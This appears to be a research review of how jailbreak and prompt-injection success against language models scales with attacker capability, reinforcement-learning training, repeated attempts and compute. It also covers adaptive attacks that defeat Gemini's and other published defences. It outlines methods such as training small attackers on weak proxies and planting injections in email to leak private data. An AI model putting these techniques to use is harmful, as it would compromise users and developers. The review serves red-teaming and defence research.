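### What makes a good attacker

Attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores were generally more successful. The paper gives the rank correlation between score and success as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Both figures indicate close agreement, since a correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

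Attack success correlated especially with the attacker's scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which fits the task, since these attackers have to persuade the target. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, because anyone could use a persuasive model to attack others.

*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) describes the mistakes a weaker model made when it ran the paper's attack agent, which plans an attack over several messages. The model underestimated its progress and sometimes mistook partial compliance for refusal, especially when the text was long or complex. Even when it chose a suitable tactic, it often wrote prompts that were too direct and detailed, which made the harmful purpose easier to detect.

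A better procedure partly offset this. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the agent succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for the best rival method using the same attacker.

### From a score gap to a success rate

To turn the trend into a formula, Panfilov and colleagues took one target at a time and compared its attackers' success rates with their capability gaps. They converted the success rates to log-odds, as they had done with the exam scores, and fitted a straight line:

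logit(success) = k × gap + b.

Here logit(success) is the log-odds of the success rate. The intercept b sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores, and the slope k sets how quickly success changes with the gap. The median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

Suppose an attacker that scores 0.60 faces a target that scores 0.80. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The formula gives 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49. This converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^2.49), so the attacker should succeed on about 8% of requests.

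| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 71% |

Each additional unit of gap divides the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. The success rates depend heavily on the intercept. For a less resistant target with the same slope and an intercept of +0.79, the three rates would be 69%, 29% and 92%.

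A released model's score stays fixed while the models available to attackers improve. By the median formula, raising an attacker's score from 0.60 to 0.90 increases its success rate against a target at 0.80 from 8% to 65%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that better open models raise the risk to systems already in use.

At the other extreme, success stayed below 20% wherever the gap was more negative than −3.5. An attacker that scores 20% faces roughly this gap against a target that scores 89%. The median formula predicts a success rate of about 0.1% there, which is too low for the experiment to check. With 50 requests, a single success counts as 2%, and zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

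### Whose skill is the formula measuring?

Each line describes one target, so the target's exam score is the same at every point on it. If A and T are the log-odds of the attacker's and the target's scores, the formula becomes

logit(success) = k × A − k × T + b.

With T fixed, the data can show how success rises with A but not how it changes with T. Assigning the target a different exam score would change b but not k. The evidence that better attackers succeed more often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that greater capability makes a target safer. Testing the second claim requires comparing targets, and if only the gap between A and T mattered, every target would have the same b.

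Four early Llama models clearly don't fit the trend, because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. PAIR and TAP had also performed poorly against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Chao and colleagues attributed to its safety training. Developers can evidently make a modest model hard to break with this kind of attack.

Safety training also complicates the comparison among the other 25 targets. Newer models tend to be more capable and have usually had more safety training, so either could be the reason when attacks on them fail. To separate the two, researchers would need models that differ in only one, such as several sizes of a model with identical safety training.

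A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU-Pro only roughly measures the skills needed for attack and defence. An attacker has to plan a conversation and work out why its last attempt failed, while a target has to recognise what a request is really for. Both skills probably improve as exam scores rise, but there is little reason to expect them to improve at the same rate. The formula assumes they do, because it subtracts one score from the other.

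The attackers also had instructions but no training in how to attack. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, against GPT-4.1 from 37% to 84.5% on a standard set of harmful requests. Its exam score presumably changed very little. The formula therefore describes prompted attackers, and a trained attacker can do much better than its exam score suggests.

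### Are bigger models harder to break?

Researchers compared the robustness of large and small models before anyone measured capability gaps. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to provoke harmful replies from models of three sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* describes the result as a correlation between size and resistance, but cautions that three sizes are too few to identify a clear trend. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings became harder to provoke as they grew, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend.

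*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) records a similar disagreement after the release of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues tried 78 existing jailbreak prompts and found GPT-4 significantly more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models also have abilities that smaller ones lack, and that attackers can exploit the ones safety training did not anticipate. For instance, a model can follow a harmful request written in a code only if it can read that code.

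*Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) describes an attack that gets the target to reason its way to harmful content by asking for a contrast with something harmless. In five model families, the larger versions were more vulnerable than the smaller ones, by an average of about 8 to 12 percentage points depending on the set of requests. The researchers think larger models follow such instructions more competently.

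Mid-sized models are sometimes the most vulnerable in their series. *JailBound* (2026) attacked three series of open models and found that the most vulnerable versions had 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. Smaller and larger versions in each series resisted better. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to vulnerability, even among models from the same developer.

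Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety tests largely track general capability. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Similarly, a newer model's resistance to an old jailbreak does not establish that its safety training was responsible.

### Capability and robustness in AI agents

Nobody seems to have repeated Panfilov and colleagues' experiment. But several groups have since tested whether more capable models are better at resisting attacks when they work as agents, which use tools and read outside material. They have mostly found a weak relationship between capability and resistance.

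In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used MMLU-Pro scores to measure capability. They gave 19 models tasks such as fixing code and deploying software, and planted prompt injections in the files and terminal output they would read. Depending on the model, the injections succeeded in 3.2% to 41.9% of cases. The correlation between this success rate and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28, which means that differences in score account statistically for about 8% of the variation (the correlation squared). With only 19 models, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance.

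The gap formula predicts a much stronger effect. With the attacker held fixed and the median slope, raising a target's score from 0.30 to 0.85 should divide the odds of a successful attack by almost 90. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance and used no attacker model, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that better attackers succeed more often, but it is evidence against using a target's exam score to predict how well it will resist attacks.

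Competitions between human attackers gave similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness, and GPT-4.5, which was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report that a later competition also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the most vulnerable of the 13 models tested.

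An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent manages to carry out the harmful action, so an incompetent agent can look robust. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), a language model rated the quality of agents' travel plans, financial articles and code. The models that produced better work were also more likely to engage in harmful actions under attack.

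Nguyen and colleagues found that injections succeeded more often against models that took more steps on ordinary tasks, with a correlation of about 0.5. Taking more steps might also expose an agent to more planted text, but the correlation disappeared when they compared runs of the same model, so some other difference between the models is probably responsible.

Robustness may not be a single property. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed the interactions of ten models in two sets of tasks and measured how much performance each model lost. A model's robustness rank on one set of tasks barely predicted its rank on the other. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest on a capability index that combines several benchmarks, and their average loss was less than half that of the other seven models, although the overall trend was not statistically significant.

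### Thinking for longer

The best evidence that a target's own capability protects it comes from giving the same model more time to reason. This doesn't change its weights, so a difference in safety training can't explain the result.

*CAVEAT* (2026) placed shopping agents in environments that steered them away from the best purchase for the user. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50% at medium effort, then stopped improving.

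Size helped less consistently. Within the GPT-5.6 series, at low effort, the rate rose from 0% for Luna to 11.7% for Terra and 51.7% for Sol, but all three sizes of GPT-5 scored 0%. The agents also did worse in the misleading shops than on the same decisions without the steering, so some could identify the best purchase and still be led away from it.

Earlier reasoning models gained less from thinking. In the competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and extra reasoning time made almost no difference to o3-mini. Newer models may use the time better, or misleading shops may be easier to reason about than the attacks people devised for that competition. Unlike PAIR, a shop also doesn't rewrite its approach after every failure.

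Comparisons between model generations fit the general trend but don't show what causes it. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. The later models differ in both capability and safety training, so either could explain the result.

### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also use their formula to estimate how long human testers will be able to jailbreak new models. They treat a human tester as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, or log-odds of 2.18. Experts' estimated accuracy on MMLU, the easier exam that MMLU-Pro is based on, is also 0.898. As targets improve, the gap becomes negative and keeps widening.

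Putting this score into the formula shows how quickly a tester's success would decline. The last column uses the less resistant target described earlier, which has the same slope.

| Target's score | Gap | Success, b = −0.79 | Success, b = +0.79 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 37% |
| 0.98 | −1.72 | 2% | 10% |

With either intercept, the attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of about 20 when the target improves from 0.898 to 0.98. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed capability, such as people, may become ineffective against future models.

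The forecast depends on the effect of the target's score, which is the part of the formula with the weakest support, and on scores near the top of the exam's range. Dziemian and colleagues count MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks that frontier models have already saturated, with more than 90% of answers correct. A rise from 97% to 98% halves the predicted odds of success, yet a few mistakes in the answer key could hide or create a difference of that size. A model can also become much more capable without its score changing, because the score has little room left to rise.

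An exam score is an even less suitable measure of a human tester's ability to attack. Someone who attacks language models for a living might score below 0.898 on questions about chemistry and law, yet attack far better than a model with that score. Similarly, Kellin Pelrine's amateur Go rank would have predicted almost no wins against superhuman programs, but he beat them after studying how another attacker had done it.

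Human attackers can also improve. They learn from each other's successes, and they can use a strong model to write or refine their attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, human attackers succeeded against every model. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of all attempts, which isn't comparable to the table's predictions because those allow up to 25 attempts per request.

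The forecast is more plausible for a tester who works alone, relies on general persuasion and gives up after a few dozen attempts. If such testers become less successful, developers will find the results hard to interpret, because a test that finds no jailbreaks could mean either that the model has none left or that the tester lacked the skill to find them.

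## Can a specialised attacker make up for being weaker overall?

In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, attackers mostly failed once the target was more capable than they were. But a Go program that lost to a novice beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. The results may differ because the attackers were prepared very differently.

| | Ring attacker in Go | Language-model attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
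| Practice beforehand | About a million games against KataGo | None |
| Number of targets | One | 29 |
| Access | Ran KataGo's network inside its own search | Saw only the target's replies |
| Goal | Win the game in any way | Obtain 50 particular harmful answers |
| Attempts | Each game counted separately | Up to 25 per request |

A language-model attacker could learn from at most 25 failures on any request, and it started the next request with only its instructions. The Go attacker also started with no knowledge of KataGo, and at that stage it lost almost every game. If the researchers had tested it then, they would have concluded that a weak player has no chance of beating a superhuman one.

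Whether specialisation can make up for being weaker also depends on the attacker's goal. The Go attacker needed only one trick because it could repeat it in every game, but a language-model attacker gains little from a trick unless it works on many different requests.

### A head start in Go

A strong player with a head start can beat KataGo without any trick. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean professional and one of the best players in the world, won a match against it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He played soundly and kept the lead he started with.

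Shin is a much better player than the ring attacker, but the ring attacker needs no handicap. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who learned the ring strategy, won even after giving a KataGo-based bot nine stones. Knowing the right weakness was therefore worth far more than two stones. The comparison is loose, because three games are a small sample and Shin presumably faced a newer network that had trained on ring positions.

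Shin's result helps show how far ahead of the best humans KataGo is in ordinary play, but unlike the ring attacker's wins, it doesn't point to a fault that KataGo's developers could repair.

### Learning from rare successes

Researchers have since given small language models the kind of practice that the Go attacker had. Four projects from 2025 and 2026 trained attackers with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, all using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets the score

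(r − m)/s,

where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

If every attempt fails, the attacker has nothing to compare and learns nothing. The Go researchers had avoided a similar problem by first training their attacker against weaker networks.

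Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, worked on this problem for prompt injections. Their attacker was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and their main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions. When trained with ordinary GRPO, the attacker found a few injections that worked and repeated them instead of looking for others. After training, it succeeded on only 5% of single attempts.

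PISmith changes the attacker's training in two ways. The first change rewards varied wording whenever the attacker's attempts become too similar, and this reward is larger while successes are rare. The second gives rare successes more weight. If one of 15 attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the success scores about 3.7 and each failure about −0.27. PISmith multiplies the success's score by about 4.5, and the multiplier shrinks to 1 as successes become common. The first change alone raised the success rate to 57%, and both together raised it to 87%.

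The attacker learned from only 100 examples in one question-answering dataset, but the 87% is an average over 13 sets of tasks, 12 of which were new to it. Without training, the same model succeeded on 16% of tasks when it used PAIR to refine its injections, and on 21% with the best prompted method.

The trained attacker also used fewer queries overall once there were more than about 440 tasks. It needed 15,000 queries to learn and then made ten attempts per task, while PAIR needed an average of 43.8 queries per task. A tester with only a few dozen cases would therefore do better to prompt an attacker than to train one.

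Qwen3-4B has half the parameters of Meta-SecAlign-8B, but it is newer and may well be more capable. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano are probably a better test of a weaker attacker. On a benchmark where the target makes a single decision, a trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5-nano 95% of the time, compared with at most 18% for the prompted methods.

On AgentDojo, which requires an agent to carry out a whole task with tools, the attacker's success rate against GPT-5-nano was only 24%. But the attacker had trained only on office tasks. When Yin and colleagues added tasks from a second benchmark to its training, the rate rose to 52%. So at least some of GPT-5-nano's apparent resistance was due to the attacker's narrow training.

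### Training against a stronger target

The attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* practised against a frozen GPT-4.1, a much more capable model than any of them. They could hold a conversation over several turns and received a separate reward for each message. This training raised the 7-billion-parameter attacker from 37% to 84.5% and a 14-billion-parameter version from 60% to 91%.

Some of these gains came from overcoming the attacker's own refusals. Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before it answers, succeeded on only 0.5% of requests before training, because it often identified the task as adversarial and censored its output. After training, it succeeded on 71% with a single message.

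But removing refusals was not enough to make a model a strong attacker. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safety training. This version succeeded on 11.5% of requests in ordinary multi-turn attacks and 35.5% with Crescendo. The 7-billion-parameter attacker reached 84.5%, although it is a much less capable model than GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that a model has to learn how to exploit a target's weaknesses, at least at the sizes they mostly tested.

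This seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that more capable attackers did better once they stopped refusing. But their attackers could make up to 25 attempts at each request, which gives a capable model more chances to use its skill. Their trend also describes attackers with similar preparation, so it doesn't rule out a trained small model beating an untrained large one.

### Training against a weaker target

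An attacker may not need to practise on the model it will later attack. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a frozen Llama 3.2 1B, which has an eighth as many parameters. They then tested the attacker on 12 other models, most far stronger than the one it had practised on.

The attacker was first trained to imitate 397 example conversations, mainly to stop it from refusing, and then trained with reinforcement learning. At each turn, it wrote four alternative messages and the target answered each one, so the conversation branched. A program discarded branches that were off-topic or in the wrong format. A small safety classifier then checked whether any reply was harmful, and the attacker earned a reward for conversations that contained a harmful reply.

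Comparing conversations that branch from the same beginning shows which message changed the outcome. In a smaller experiment, branching raised the average success rate against five commercial models from 68.7% with separate conversations to 77.3%.

The training almost failed because the attacker stopped reliably following its output format. It had to label its private plan and its message to the target, but reinforcement learning penalised everything in a failed conversation, including correct labels. As a result, the share of invalid outputs grew from almost zero to over 70%. Guo and colleagues solved this by exempting the labels from the penalty.

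The finished attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of 200 harmful requests, using one conversation of up to five turns for each. After the imitation stage alone, the average was 37%. The gains were largest on some of the models that had resisted best:

| Target | After imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 71% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3% | 53.5% |
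| Grok 4 | 7.5% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 86% |

A different judge, GPT-4o, scored these tests, so the attacker had not simply learned to fool the classifier that rewarded it. Three of the researchers also rated 132 replies, and their ratings agreed substantially with GPT-4o's.

The attacker learned from up to 160,000 conversations with the small Llama model, but needed an average of only 2.8 queries per request against ten of the new targets. Anyone can download the small model and practise on it in private. The developer of a stronger model would see only the last few messages, so limiting queries would do little to stop such an attacker.

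### Training for new goals

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester described, including goals it had not been trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B on goals taken from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, and held back others, mostly ones that ordinary safety datasets rarely cover. For each goal, a much larger Qwen model suggested specific examples, ways to disguise the request and criteria for judging the reply.

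The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it had trained on, up from 34% before training. On the new goals, it improved only from 21% to 29%, although another version reached 38%. Success on some of the new goals peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialised.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable because a language model judged success on the familiar goals, while garak's own detectors, which mostly match fixed patterns, judged it on the new ones. Some new goals also had a success rate of zero because the larger model had changed their details so much that the attacker was pursuing something the detector was not designed to catch. Still, the small gain on new goals suggests that an attacker that does well on one list of harms may not do well on another.

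### How the four attackers compare

These are the main results for one attacker from each project. The success rates come from different tests, so the changes within a row mean more than the differences between rows.

| Attacker | Practised against | Before | After | Beyond its training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 81.5% | Both averages are for 12 new targets |
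| Qwen3-8B | One of three open models | 34% | 85% | 21% before and 29% after on new goals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 | 37% | 84.5% | 74.5% to 88.5% on three new targets |
| Qwen3-4B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 16% with PAIR | 87% | Average includes 12 new sets of tasks |

Qwen2.5 7B's result on new targets is less impressive than it looks because those targets, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, are all much weaker than GPT-4.1. Of the four attackers, only the Llama one moved from a weak target to much stronger ones. Qwen3-8B mostly attacked models of about its own size, so its results provide little evidence about whether a weaker attacker can win.

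Several of these small attackers also had help from stronger models. For example, GPT-4.1 judged the training attempts in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, and the larger Qwen model prepared Qwen3-8B's instructions. The Llama attacker depended less on such help because a small classifier supplied its rewards.

### What more attempts buy

An attacker without any training can compensate by trying more often. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes one of the simplest ways to do this, which is to keep sending randomly altered versions of the same request. If N is the number of attempts and A is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once, it found that

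−log(A) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the attack and the target. When A is close to 1, −log(A) is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − A. The failure rate then falls as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that the same kind of curve appears when language models make repeated attempts at ordinary problems.

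For a single request with independent attempts, the attacker's failure rate falls exponentially instead. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, attribute the difference to the mix of requests. Attacks on the easy requests succeed early, so the remaining requests are increasingly hard and progress slows.

They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the failure rate is then proportional to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. A tester who has made n attempts at each request can use this to predict the success rate after N attempts:

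A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attacker has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts at each. The table compares two values of α with a test set in which all requests are equally hard.

| Attempts per request | All equally hard | α = 0.4 | α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 84% | 68% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 94% | 75% |

All three attackers are equally successful after 100 attempts, but a hundred times as many attempts would bring one close to full success and improve another only modestly. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

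The best attacker can therefore depend on how many attempts it gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text did worse than the more sophisticated ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Someone with time for twenty attempts would have chosen the wrong attack if they had compared only the first.

The formula implies that every request eventually succeeds, because the beta distribution doesn't allow for a group of requests whose success probability is exactly zero. After a hundred failures, we can't tell whether a request will never work or works once in 10,000 attempts. Predictions slightly beyond the measured range are therefore much safer than the claim that every request will succeed given enough attempts.

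A better attack can raise both the chance of success on the first attempt and the rate at which success grows with more attempts. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that success grew slowly, as a polynomial, when they only sampled repeatedly, but exponentially when they added an adversarial prompt injection. One possible explanation is that the injection makes even the hardest requests reasonably likely to succeed. If every request has at least a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, fewer than one in 20,000 requests will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

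### Measuring effort by computation

Counting attempts can be misleading, because some take far more computation than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead adds up the arithmetic operations of the attacker, the target and the judge. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (word fragments) takes about 2 × N × L operations. A target with 70 billion parameters therefore needs almost nine times as much computation as an attacker with 8 billion for the same amount of text. Using a small attacker saves little when most of the computation goes into running the target.

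*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four families of attack. It found that a simple method, having a language model rewrite the prompt, tended to use computation more efficiently than optimising the prompt mathematically. It also found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, so the same amount of computation can produce very different success rates depending on the attacker's goal.

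Their curves rise quickly at first and then level off, whereas the power law keeps rising slowly towards 100%. The two can look alike over the range an experiment covers but predict different results for a much larger budget.

Optimising a prompt further is often less useful than sampling more replies to it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) added repeated sampling to existing attacks and obtained more harmful answers with less computation. AutoDAN, one such attack, evolves its prompts over many rounds, but sampling was more efficient than this evolution on every model tested. Further optimisation sometimes made a prompt worse.

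More computation does generally help the attacker, though. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, even against adversarially trained models.

### How much general skill can practice replace?

The slope of Panfilov and colleagues' trend can be used to roughly compare these advantages with general skill. By the median slope, a prompted attacker would have to raise its exam score from 50% to about 78% to gain as much as the 7-billion-parameter attacker gained from training against GPT-4.1. The Llama attacker's improvement against Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.5% to 71%, corresponds to a rise in exam score from 50% to about 95%.

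In this example, making more attempts compensates for weaker general ability less than training does. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 with α = 0.4 raises success from 60% to 84%, which corresponds to an increase in exam score from 50% to about 67%. These conversions are rough because the slope comes from prompted attackers that faced other targets and had up to 25 attempts. Still, they suggest that a few days of training can matter as much as a large difference in general ability.

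General ability still helps a trained attacker. When Guo and colleagues repeated a smaller version of their experiment with a 3-billion-parameter attacker instead of the 8-billion one, success against GPT-4o fell from 77.5% to 59%. The difference was smaller with SEMA, a rival training method that *Learning to Attack and Defend* also tested. A 3-billion-parameter SEMA attacker succeeded on 80.5% of requests against GPT-4.1, and a 14-billion one on 84.5%.

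The Go attacker specialised in exploiting KataGo and seldom beat other strong Go programs. The Llama attacker seems to have learned how to get past refusals, and chat models from different companies are similar enough for this to work on many of them. It could also adjust to each target during the conversation. It obtained a harmful reply on the first turn in 26% of conversations and on the fourth in 60%.

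The trained attacker can write a new prompt when a model refuses, which may be why it transferred so much better than the finished prompts that Mehrotra and colleagues copied from one model to another. Pelrine had a similar advantage over the Go attacker, since he could adapt the ring strategy when a different program made an unexpected move.

An attacker can also have a high success rate while finding few weaknesses. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the trained attacker almost always presented its requests as material for a novel or other fiction. Encouraging more varied wording lowered its success rate by about ten percentage points and mostly produced new versions of the same idea. Such an attacker may break a model on hundreds of requests but reveal only one weakness, much like the ring attacker.

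All the targets in these four projects date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's more recent attack model, GPT-Red, had less success against GPT-5.6 than against earlier GPT models, so a small attacker that beat Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 might do much worse against current models. The attackers compared here also practised against frozen targets, so no developer was fixing weaknesses as the attackers found them.

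## Do defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

A developer who learns of an attack can train the model to resist it and then repeat the attack to check that the training worked. Passing this test is weak evidence that the model will resist other attacks. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock keeps losing to "always paper" and switches to "always scissors". The player now beats "always paper" in every game but loses every game to "always rock", so its exploitability has risen from 0.1 to 1.

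Testing a defence against an old attack measures only that attack's success rate. An attacker who acts after the developer can choose any attack it has the resources to carry out, so the developer needs to know the highest success rate among all of those attacks. If the attacker can still use the old attack, the highest rate is at least as high as the one measured in the test, and it may be much higher. Testing with newly built attacks gives a closer estimate, but still only a lower bound.

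Once the developer releases the defended model, the attacker again has a fixed model to search for failures. KataGo's retrained networks repeatedly beat the attackers they had trained against, then lost to new ones.

### Gemini's old and new attackers

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether text planted in an email or calendar event could make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker. The attacker didn't know this information in advance, so it developed each injection on invented examples. The researchers then measured how often the injection worked on 500 others. In every setting, the best of three automated attacks succeeded on more than 70% of examples against Gemini 2.0 without defences. Building a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

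For Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of successful injections and trained the model to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. They then tried 1,799 prompts with injections built against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on the old model and 18% on the new one. But when they built new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, some worked far more often:

| Tool | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
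| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP (the tree search that Mehrotra and colleagues introduced) and Actor Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles strings of random-looking tokens. The training clearly helped, lowering the attacks' success rates by an average of 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose whichever method works best, and TAP still worked almost every time on the calendar. It also needed only 2,160 queries to build its injection, half as many as against Gemini 2.0.

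The training data included the email tool but not the calendar, which may explain TAP's success on the calendar, although the other two attacks' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email. Shi and colleagues also suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made the defence less effective. They had previously seen that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

They also tested eight defences that leave the model unchanged, such as extra instructions and separate classifiers, against each of the three attacks on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks built with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks built without it. In the other eight they did worse, possibly because the defence left the weakness in place but made it harder to detect, during the search, which changes were improving the attack. A tester should therefore try attacks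 built with and without the defence, and use the highest success rate.

One simple defence held up well. It adds a warning, after the retrieved text, that the model must not reveal private information. With this warning, TAP succeeded on the calendar only 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The warning may be hard to use in a real product, since users sometimes want the model to share private information with people they trust. Shi and colleagues also think it probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs just one unauthorised action, than against more complex attacks.

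### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences from earlier work. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some check for tampering using information the attacker isn't supposed to have. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

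The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. Many attacks needed little computation anyway. When their automated search found a working prompt injection, it had used a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the target and the defence.

These results compare that search with a standard injection that the benchmark's designers had written in advance:

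| Target | Added defence | Standard injection | Adaptive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | None beyond its own training | 5% | 96% |

The standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without the filter, so it couldn't show whether the filter helped. The adaptive search showed that the filter helped somewhat. But the filter also blocked legitimate work, and Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

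The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its maximum thinking budget, to write the injections, so these results don't show a weak attacker beating a strong target. In the first two rows, the attacker and target were the same model. However, a small attacker may be enough if it can train, as Yin and colleagues found with a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the injections in their test could not have changed such a plan, however the attacker worded them. These defences don't depend on a model recognising the attack, but they work only for tasks the system can plan in advance.

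The study also included a competition with over 500 human attackers. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

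### What happens when both sides spend more?

An attacker with unlimited computing power can eventually break almost any of these defences, so a developer may care more about how quickly the computing power needed for an attack rises. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by a team that includes some of the researchers who attacked KataGo, measures this for models of many sizes. It also includes a comparison missing from Panfilov and colleagues' data, between models that differ in size but had the same training.

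Most of the experiments used ten models from the Pythia family, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Others used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. These tasks have definite answers, so the experiments needed no judge. An attack succeeded if a model classified a text correctly but got it wrong after the attacker added a short string of tokens.

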